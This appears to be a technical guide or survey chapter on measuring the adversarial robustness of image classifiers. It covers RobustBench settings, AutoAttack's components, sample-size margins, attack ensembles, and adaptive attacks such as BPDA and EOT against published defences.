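Most researchers now follow the protocol that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, set out for their public ranking. For ImageNet it has these settings:

- The threat model is white-box and untargeted, with the usual budget of 4/255.
- The attack is AutoAttack.
- The test uses a fixed selection of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images.
- The tester first resizes and crops each photograph to the network's input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and then attacks the cropped image.

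RobustBench excludes defences that make random choices, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks can badly overestimate their robustness. Evaluating such a defence requires an attack designed for it.

Preprocessing can change the score considerably. Most networks normalise their input by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. The attack budget applies before this step. A tester who mistakenly applies a budget of 4/255 afterwards limits the real change to about 0.9/255, because 4 × 0.225 = 0.9. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 72.46% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained Swin-B at 1/255 and 56.12% at 4/255, so the mistake would add more than 16 points to the score.

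Image size also affects the score. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a defended network that scores 57.7% on images 224 pixels wide and 59.4% on images 320 pixels wide. Testers should therefore report the input size along with the budget.

The table gives leading results at 4/255 under AutoAttack, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test images |
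|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ordinary training | 86.13% | 0.00% | 10,000 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | 78.53% | 59.56% | 10,000 |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 5,000 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 5,000 |

MeanSparse Swin-L led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet when Bunzel compiled it in July 2026. The newest model in the whole benchmark dated from 2024, so the ranking no longer reliably shows the best published result. AdvXL, by Wang and colleagues, is not in the ranking even though it scores almost nine points higher than the leader.

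The MeanSparse score may also be too high. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to a network after training. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced the score to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%. The ImageNet version needs the same check before anyone treats its lead over plain Swin-L as real.

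### What larger networks and more data contribute

AdvXL's lead comes mainly from scale. Its largest network has about a billion weights, and Wang and colleagues trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they used a long first stage with shrunken images and weak attacks, then a short second stage with full-size images and three-step attacks. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the previous record holder, and they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without the two stages.

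Their smaller experiments show that the benefit of a larger network depends on the amount of training data. Under a 20-step PGD attack, moving from a large network to a huge one added only 0.2 points of accuracy when both were trained on standard ImageNet, but 2.2 points when they were trained on a version with ten times as many images. Scale also changed which of two network designs scored higher. With ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt network beat a vision transformer by 54.2% to 52.5%. With larger networks and 400 million extra images, the transformer scored higher, by 62.2% to 58.5%.

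Designers should therefore compare a new defence with adversarial training on the same network, using similar data and computing power. Suppose a new defence reaches 58% on Swin-L. This is far above the 34.96% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but slightly below what adversarial training achieves on Swin-L.

More data without adversarial training gives a different kind of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not use the models' gradients and had no perturbation budget. They included geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and other image faults, and changes of artistic style. The average attack success rate followed the formula

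success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

so ten times as much data lowered it by about 3.2 percentage points. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the formula predicts a fall from about 36% to 23%. Ten times as many weights lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The larger models had usually also trained on more data, so neither figure isolates one cause. Careful selection of the data helped as well: the best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

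These figures can't replace a test at 4/255. Swinv2-L, an ordinary network, did well in this study, with an attack success rate of 16.8%, but an ordinary Swin-L, from the same family, gets every image wrong under AutoAttack.

### How many images are enough

A score on a sample of images is an estimate of the score on all images of the same kind. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is approximately

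1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a robust accuracy of 55% and 1,000 images, this is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

| Test images | 95% margin at 55% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Results for the adversarially trained Swin-L show how much the sample can matter. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% on a random sample of 1,000 images, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% on 10,000. The 2.7-point gap is within the smaller sample's margin of about 3.0 points. But comparing the 62.3% directly with the leaderboard would have made plain Swin-L appear to beat MeanSparse.

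The margin covers only chance variation in the choice of images. It doesn't account for a weak attack, which always inflates the defence's score, however many images the tester uses.

### Comparing two defences on the same images

Two defences are easier to compare if the tester runs both on the same images. Some photographs are hard for every model and others easy, and on a shared sample these differences largely cancel out. Suppose defence A scores 57% and defence B 55% on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

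| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 520 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 400 |

Only the 80 images on which the defences disagree help to separate them. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin is about

1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 50 and c = 30, the difference is 2.0 points and the margin is 1.7 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had used a separate sample of 1,000 images for each defence, the margin would have been about 4.4 points, and chance could easily have produced the same lead.

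Other researchers can compare two defences, A and B, image by image only if the tester publishes the result for each image along with the total. Testing both on the same images doesn't make the attacks on them equally strong. If A's design obstructs the gradients and B's does not, A may score higher because the attack failed.

ALP's gain from 16.3% to 16.5% on Tiny ImageNet amounted to two images out of 1,000. Even if the two models agreed on every other image, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time by chance.

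### Choosing the images fairly

The margins above assume that the tester drew the images at random. Pestana and colleagues showed how much a non-random choice can distort the result. They collected photographs from Flickr, kept those that three ordinary networks all labelled correctly, and built a set of images that were hard to attack. They ran PGD with a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, on an undefended ResNet. The network scored 0% on a set of easily attacked images and 99.8% on the hard-to-attack set. With a defence that applies random image transformations, the scores were 5.9% and 93.9%, so the choice of images mattered far more than the defence.

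These sets are deliberately extreme, and a tester is unlikely to produce such a large gap by accident, but smaller distortions are easy to introduce. For example, validation files often sit in one folder per class, with 50 images in each, so the first 1,000 files cover only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Testers also commonly attack only the images that the model already labels correctly. This saves time because the other images count as failures anyway, but the tester must still include them in the total. The adversarially trained Swin-L classifies 78.53% of images correctly when they are clean and 59.56% under attack. Measured only on the images it first got right, its score would be 59.56/78.53, or 75.8%, which is not comparable with any figure on the leaderboard.

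RobustBench's fixed selection is the safest choice. A tester who needs a smaller sample can draw it at random before running any attack and publish the list of files.

### Testing with little computing power

Someone with a single GPU can still run a useful test on ImageNet if the defence works with an existing network, for example by smoothing the input. Croce and colleagues offer more than 80 defended models for download, so no training is necessary. If the defence requires training, starting from an existing network takes about one week on eight GPUs, instead of the three weeks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues estimated. A tester without the resources for that can use CIFAR-10 and try at least two kinds of network, one with ReLUs and one with smooth units.

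Limited computing time is usually better spent on stronger attacks than on more images. Mosbach and colleagues first measured 31.8% accuracy under attack for the released ALP model, with a margin of about ±2.9 points from a sample of 1,000 images. A stronger attack then lowered the accuracy by 28.2 points. A tester can also save time by running a quick attack first and using slower ones only on the images where it fails.

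The claim should match the test. A good result on CIFAR-10 supports a claim about that dataset, for the tested budget and networks. It does not show that the method "scales" or protects image classifiers in general. A good result on MNIST alone supports hardly any claim about photographs. A bad result is more informative because it refutes any claim that covers the tested network and dataset, but the method may still work in another network, as the gradient penalty did. With 1,000 ImageNet images, the tester can report a score such as 55% ± 3.1 points, but should not claim to beat a rival defence that scores 54% without a paired comparison.

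## Running several strong and different attacks

Adding attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only if the new ones succeed on images where earlier ones failed, so the attacks have to search in different ways. Two attacks that follow the same misleading gradient will usually fail on the same images.

### What makes attacks different

Attacks differ in what they search for. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD searches among changes no larger than a set limit, ε, for the one that raises the loss most. A smallest-change attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel the image, with no limit set in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sorts the attacks in its benchmark by this distinction and by the attacker's knowledge.

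Attacks also differ in the information they need. A gradient-based attack needs the model's weights, while a query-only attack sends images to the model and uses only its outputs. Some query-only attacks estimate the gradient from how the model's scores change when the image changes slightly. Others use only the top label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the model mislabels and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. Query-only attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries, but they can still work when a defence has made the gradient useless.

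The choice of loss also matters, because a gradient-based attack follows the gradient of the loss. An attack may lower the model's confidence in the correct label or raise its confidence in a chosen wrong one, and one approach can succeed where the other fails.

Some attacks with different names are nearly the same. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, starting from the original image. PGD does the same from a random starting point. Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical and advise testers to run one of them and a different attack. They also warn against testing only with the attack the designers used in training, since the model may have learned to stop little besides that attack.

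### AutoAttack's four parts

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, whose settings are all fixed in advance so that the result doesn't depend on how well a tester tunes them.

The first part is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. APGD works as follows:

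1. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range.
2. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.
3. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then, unless it halved the step size at that checkpoint.
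4. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and continues from there.

In a 100-step run, APGD's checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more finely later. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same loss for every attack. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models.

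This first part uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. Suppose an image has logits of 5 for "panda", 2 for "gibbon" and 1 for "bear". Multiplying all logits by 100 gives 500, 200 and 100 without changing any of the model's answers. But the probability of "gibbon" is now about e⁻³⁰⁰, which an ordinary computation rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

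The second part is therefore APGD with another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the panda, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is still −0.75. The loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong label.

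AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims separately at each of the nine most likely wrong labels t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Outside MNIST, nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted ones in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points.

The third part, FAB, is a smallest-change attack. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong label as flat, estimates the nearest point on it, moves towards that point, and repeats. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact. The one-pixel panda classifier described earlier has a score of 14 and weights whose sizes add up to 6, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the score to zero is 14/6, or about 2.3 steps. AutoAttack counts FAB's result as a success only if the change is within ε.

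The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image, keeps a change if it helps, and stops after 5,000 queries.

### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence dropped from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 random starts that needed much more computation.

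The table shows why the set needs a variety of attacks. It gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences, named after their lead designers, under each attack in the set.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
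| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Pang's model looks very robust against attacks that use cross-entropy loss but has no robustness against those that use DLR loss. FAB left Xiao's model at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, while Square Attack lowered that model's accuracy more than any of the gradient-based attacks did. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, coming within 12 percentage points of the strongest single attack on every model. Each of the other three fell at least 58 points short of the strongest attack on at least one model.

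### Scoring each image by its worst case

Suppose a model labels ten clean images correctly. Attack A then breaks images 1 to 4 and attack B breaks images 3 to 7.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attack B | – | – | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – |
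| Withstood both | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The model scores 60% against A and 50% against B, for an average of 55%. But an attacker can try both attacks on every image and keep whichever works, so only images 8, 9 and 10 count as defended. The correct score is 30%. In symbols,

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over attacks a of 1[h(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where a(xᵢ) is the altered image that attack a produces. The minimum comes before the average, so one success is enough to count the image as broken.

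Averaging over attacks also lets weak attacks raise a model's score. If the tester adds a third attack that breaks only image 3, the average rises from 55% to about 67%, although the model hasn't changed. The per-image score stays at 30%, and no extra attack can raise it. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of DeepSec, a testing platform from 2019.

AutoAttack runs each part only on the images that survived the earlier ones, which leaves the per-image score unchanged.

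The combined score is often close to that of the best single attack. Across the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, the largest gap was 2.2 points. Most of the benefit of running several attacks comes from not having to know beforehand which one will work.

### Smallest-change attacks and robustness curves

A fixed-budget attack gives the score at one ε. A smallest-change attack finds a distance for each image, and a single run yields robust accuracy at every ε. Suppose such an attack finds these smallest changes, in steps of 1/255, for two defences:

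| Image | Defence A | Defence B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Average | 8 | 7.5 | 9.75 |

Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest change is larger than the budget. At 5/255, defence A has a robust accuracy of 50% (two of four images) and defence B has 100%. At 10/255, A still has 50% but B has 0%. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget ε gives the robustness curve. The two curves cross, so neither defence is better at every budget. Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that the ranking of defences could change with the budget and with the number of attack steps.

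A fixed-budget attack can produce a curve too, but the tester has to search for the smallest successful budget on each image. Either way, every point on the curve is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

### Which attacks find the smallest changes?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image. A gradient step usually takes two passes, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the gradient.

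For each image, they took the smallest change that any attack had found and drew the robustness curve from these results. They then measured how close each attack came to it:

optimality = (c · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here c is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Suppose c is 1, ε₀ is 10, the area under the best curve is 4 and the area under the attack's curve is 5.5. The attack's optimality is then (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 4), or 75%. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%.

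No attack averaged 100% across the models. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, a targeted version of APGD scored highest, at 97.6%. For ℓ2 changes, the highest score was 92.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports APGD's approach of adapting the step size during the attack.

Versions of the same attack in different software libraries can give very different results. For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the summed size of the changes to an input, APGD's original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library scored only about 26%. ART used five random starts by default, so it ran out of passes before it had tried small budgets. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, and the version in AdvLib scored 97% with the DLR loss. A test report that names only "APGD" therefore leaves out details readers need, such as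 the library, the loss and the number of starts.

### Choosing the set automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's parts by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let a program choose from 11 attacks. The program repeatedly added the attack and number of steps that fooled the model on the most additional images per step. They proved that a set built this way achieves, on the model used to build it, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate for the same number of steps.

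They built their sets of attacks on two older CIFAR-10 models and tried them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. In all but one case, the new sets were at least as strong as the earlier ones, and in 29 cases they gave the lowest robust accuracy known at the time. The differences were mostly tiny. For the top CIFAR-10 defence, the score fell from AutoAttack's 66.58% to 66.53%, a difference of five images out of 10,000. AutoAttack's scores for conventional defences like these were hard to improve on with a general-purpose set.

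In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* extended this approach from a single ε to whole robustness curves. It used seven smallest-change attacks (PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin). APGDmin, a new version of APGD, shrinks each image's budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Each attack could also aim at the nine most likely wrong labels, and most could restart from five random points. A single run could use up to 1,000 passes.

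The researchers tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 models to choose sets of attacks and kept 13 for the comparison with AutoAttack. Starting from an empty set, a program repeatedly added passes to whichever attack raised the average optimality most per added pass. It produced sets for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. For ℓ∞ changes, the 4,000-pass set had 800 passes for FMN, 800 for APGDmin with cross-entropy and 2,400 for APGDmin with DLR, most of them for random restarts.

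The table compares the 12,000-pass sets with AutoAttack on the 13 reserved models. "Usual ε" means the standard budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the usual ε | Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
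| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For ℓ2, even the 4,000-pass set was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual ε. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-pass set. The researchers also built sets for ℓ0 changes, which AutoAttack does not cover.

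For ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual ε. It also needs less computation than the largest set, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. On the 13 models, it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image. The comparison over whole curves is less direct, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. The researchers ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines.

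A tester who needs one score for an ℓ∞ claim can therefore keep using AutoAttack. Adding the new sets is worthwhile for an ℓ2 claim or a full curve.

### Rankings that change with the budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* also measured how much the choice of ε affects rankings. Over the budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2 perturbations, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞ perturbations.

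To rank defences without choosing an ε, the researchers proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI):

DOI = (area under the defence's robustness curve) / (area under the best possible curve from the same group of defences)

The best possible curve comes from an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the defence in the group that withstands the largest change. The area under a robustness curve equals the average smallest change that fools the model, counting images it already mislabels as zero. In the four-image example, the areas are therefore 8 for defence A, 7.5 for defence B and 9.75 for the imaginary model. Defence A has a DOI of 8/9.75, or 82%, and defence B has 77%.

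Ranking defences by DOI instead of robust accuracy at a single perturbation size can change which one comes first. On CIFAR-10, the defence with the highest DOI for ℓ∞ changes scored 87.7%, while another scored 83.8%. At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, the first had a robust accuracy of 66.7% and the second 67.9%.

A single index omits information that the curves contain. Defence A has the higher DOI in the example, but B is better for a user who expects attacks of at most 5/255. The index also includes very large budgets, at which an altered image may no longer show its original class. It also depends on which defences are in the group, so adding one that withstands larger changes on some images lowers every other defence's DOI.

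Each norm also needs its own index. On CIFAR-10, the defence with the highest DOI for ℓ∞ changes had a DOI of only 25.5% for ℓ1 changes. A model trained against ℓ1 changes had the highest DOI for them, 81.9%, but its DOI for ℓ∞ changes was 43.3%.

The nested budgets let evaluators reject a weak defence early. More passes can only lower a curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, running more passes on the new one can't reverse the result. But the established defence's curve is still an upper bound, and an attack designed for that defence might lower it too.

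### Where a standard set stops being enough

All the attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* follow gradients, and its researchers acknowledge that their sets cannot fairly test defences that obscure them. AutoAttack includes Square Attack as a partial safeguard, but this is not enough for the three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes:

- Defences whose gradients are zero for most inputs. If a defence rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, a very small change usually leaves the output as it was. The slope is then zero and PGD does not move. Query-only attacks still work but are generally weaker.
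- Defences that make random choices while classifying. The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy.
- Defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input, for instance by searching for a cleaned-up version of the image. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that search is very difficult or extremely expensive.

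These defences can be useful, and some randomised ones have proofs of robustness. Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if someone develops a standard attack that works reliably on these defences.

AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness even when the defence follows all three rules. Xiao's k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so the network's output jumps as the image changes. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

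The clue was that Square Attack had beaten the gradient-based parts despite having less information. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other parts have finished. RobustBench marks these entries as possibly unreliable and invites other researchers to attack them.

The score can be wrong even without a warning, because a defence may obstruct all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Designers can also adjust a defence until it does well against AutoAttack, whose settings are public and fixed. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. The next test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying how that defence works.

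## Fitting the attack to the defence

A tester can design an adaptive attack only once the defence is fully specified, and may use everything the threat model lets the attacker know. If the designers later change the defence, the tester needs a new attack fitted to the changed version. AutoAttack, by contrast, is a static attack because it treats every model the same way.

### Three rounds of re-tests

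Early papers on defences rarely included an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. They used a stronger attack than the designers had, and six methods did much worse than their designers believed, even though the attack ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against each detector, all ten failed.

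The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims stood.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences. By then nearly all designers were running adaptive attacks of their own, but every defence proved much weaker than claimed.

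| Re-test | Defences | Broken at least partly | Designers who had used adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 | About a third |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, so their result, that all thirteen failed, is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they picked the defences before knowing the results and reported every result. The designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the findings.

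Many designers tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defences. Tramèr and colleagues object that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving an old adaptive attack is therefore only a basic check.

The cycle has continued since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works in practice, but it lowers clean accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models.

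### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they found each attack, including the attempts that failed. Their method comes down to these steps:

1. Read the paper and the code to find out what the defence computes when it classifies an image.
2. Guess why ordinary attacks fail, and test the guess with a small experiment.
3. Attack the complete system, including any step that alters the image before classification.
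4. Find the parts that matter most and aim at those, keeping the attack as simple as possible.
5. Choose a loss whose maximum really means success.
6. Try other search methods and settings.
7. Revise the guess in the light of what failed, and repeat.

Running an existing attack on the complete system can be enough to break a defence. One defence compressed and reconstructed each image before classifying it. Its designers had attacked only the bare classifier and then checked whether compression undid the attack's effect. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression so that gradients could pass through it, and ran an existing attack on the whole system. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per digit image, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

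Simplifying helps most with complicated defences. One classifier combined three networks, random sampling, a detector and a score with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. An attack on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and most of the altered images also got past the detector.

Sometimes an evaluation is flawed only because of the attack's settings. Another defence combined several networks trained to disagree with each other. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, but their attacks ran for only ten steps.

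| Change to the attack, added in turn | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Many defences contain a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack such defences. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker computes gradients using a smooth function that does nearly the same thing as the original step.

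Suppose a defence applies a step g to the image x and passes the result to a network f. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest replacement is a step that changes nothing, which has a slope of 1. This gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

In other words, the attacker computes the bare network's gradient at the processed image and uses it to alter the original image.

Suppose the one-pixel classifier from the first section, with the score 3 · red − 2 · green + blue − 10, is defended by rounding each value to the nearest multiple of 4. The pixel (120, 200, 64) passes through unchanged, so the answer is still "panda". Rounding cancels any change of one step, so the measured slopes are zero and PGD does not change the pixel. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and finds slopes of 3, −2 and 1. With a budget of four steps, it produces the same altered pixel as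 FGSM did, (116, 204, 60). These values are also multiples of 4, so rounding does not change them and the answer is again "gibbon".

The attacker has to keep the defence's original step on the forward pass. In the 2018 tests, replacing it on both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless. BPDA also needs a replacement that closely resembles the original step, and it often takes more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate.

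Thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defences, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for this format and measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. The re-test used BPDA to replace each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA lowered this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

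### Averaging over randomness

To deal with the noisy gradients of a randomised defence, an attacker can average them over many random choices. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓ L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_{rᵢ}(x), y)

Here r is the defence's random choice, E_r is the average over all such choices, and r₁ to rₙ are the n choices the attacker samples. The first two expressions are equal because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes.

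Suppose the average slope for one colour value is 1, and single measurements vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One measurement has the right sign only about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements cuts the standard deviation to 1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 raises that to about 98%.

One 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* used EOT to carry out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

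The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. The designers of the defence Mixup Inference, which blends each image with randomly chosen others, instead ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished images, measuring about 57% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed each step's gradient through the full set of random blends and measured a robust accuracy of 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

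Attacking some defences requires both tools. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and adding averaging over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%.

### A loss whose maximum means success

A larger loss should always mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss with this property consistent. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can maximise the loss and still fail.

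"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defences, one of which used a separate scoring network for each class. This defence chose the label with the highest score and rejected the image if that score was too low. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. To get an image labelled "gibbon", for example, a better attack would maximise the gibbon score minus the highest other score.

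| Image | Panda | Gibbon | Bear | Designers' loss | Better loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Altered version A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −3 |
| Altered version B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The designers' loss ranks version A above version B, even though the system still labels A "panda" and B fools it. The better loss ranks B higher. Tramèr and colleagues used a loss of this kind to target each wrong class in turn. Once the target class had the highest score, they raised that score further to avoid rejection. With the system set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

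Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found a similar fault in AutoAttack's results for a newer type of defence. The defence gives every class a "dummy" twin, and training steers adversarial pandas towards "dummy panda", which the system then reports as "panda". AutoAttack's losses treat a shift from "panda" to "dummy panda" as progress, although the final answer stays the same. A real success requires

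max(z_panda, z_dummy panda) < highest logit among all other classes

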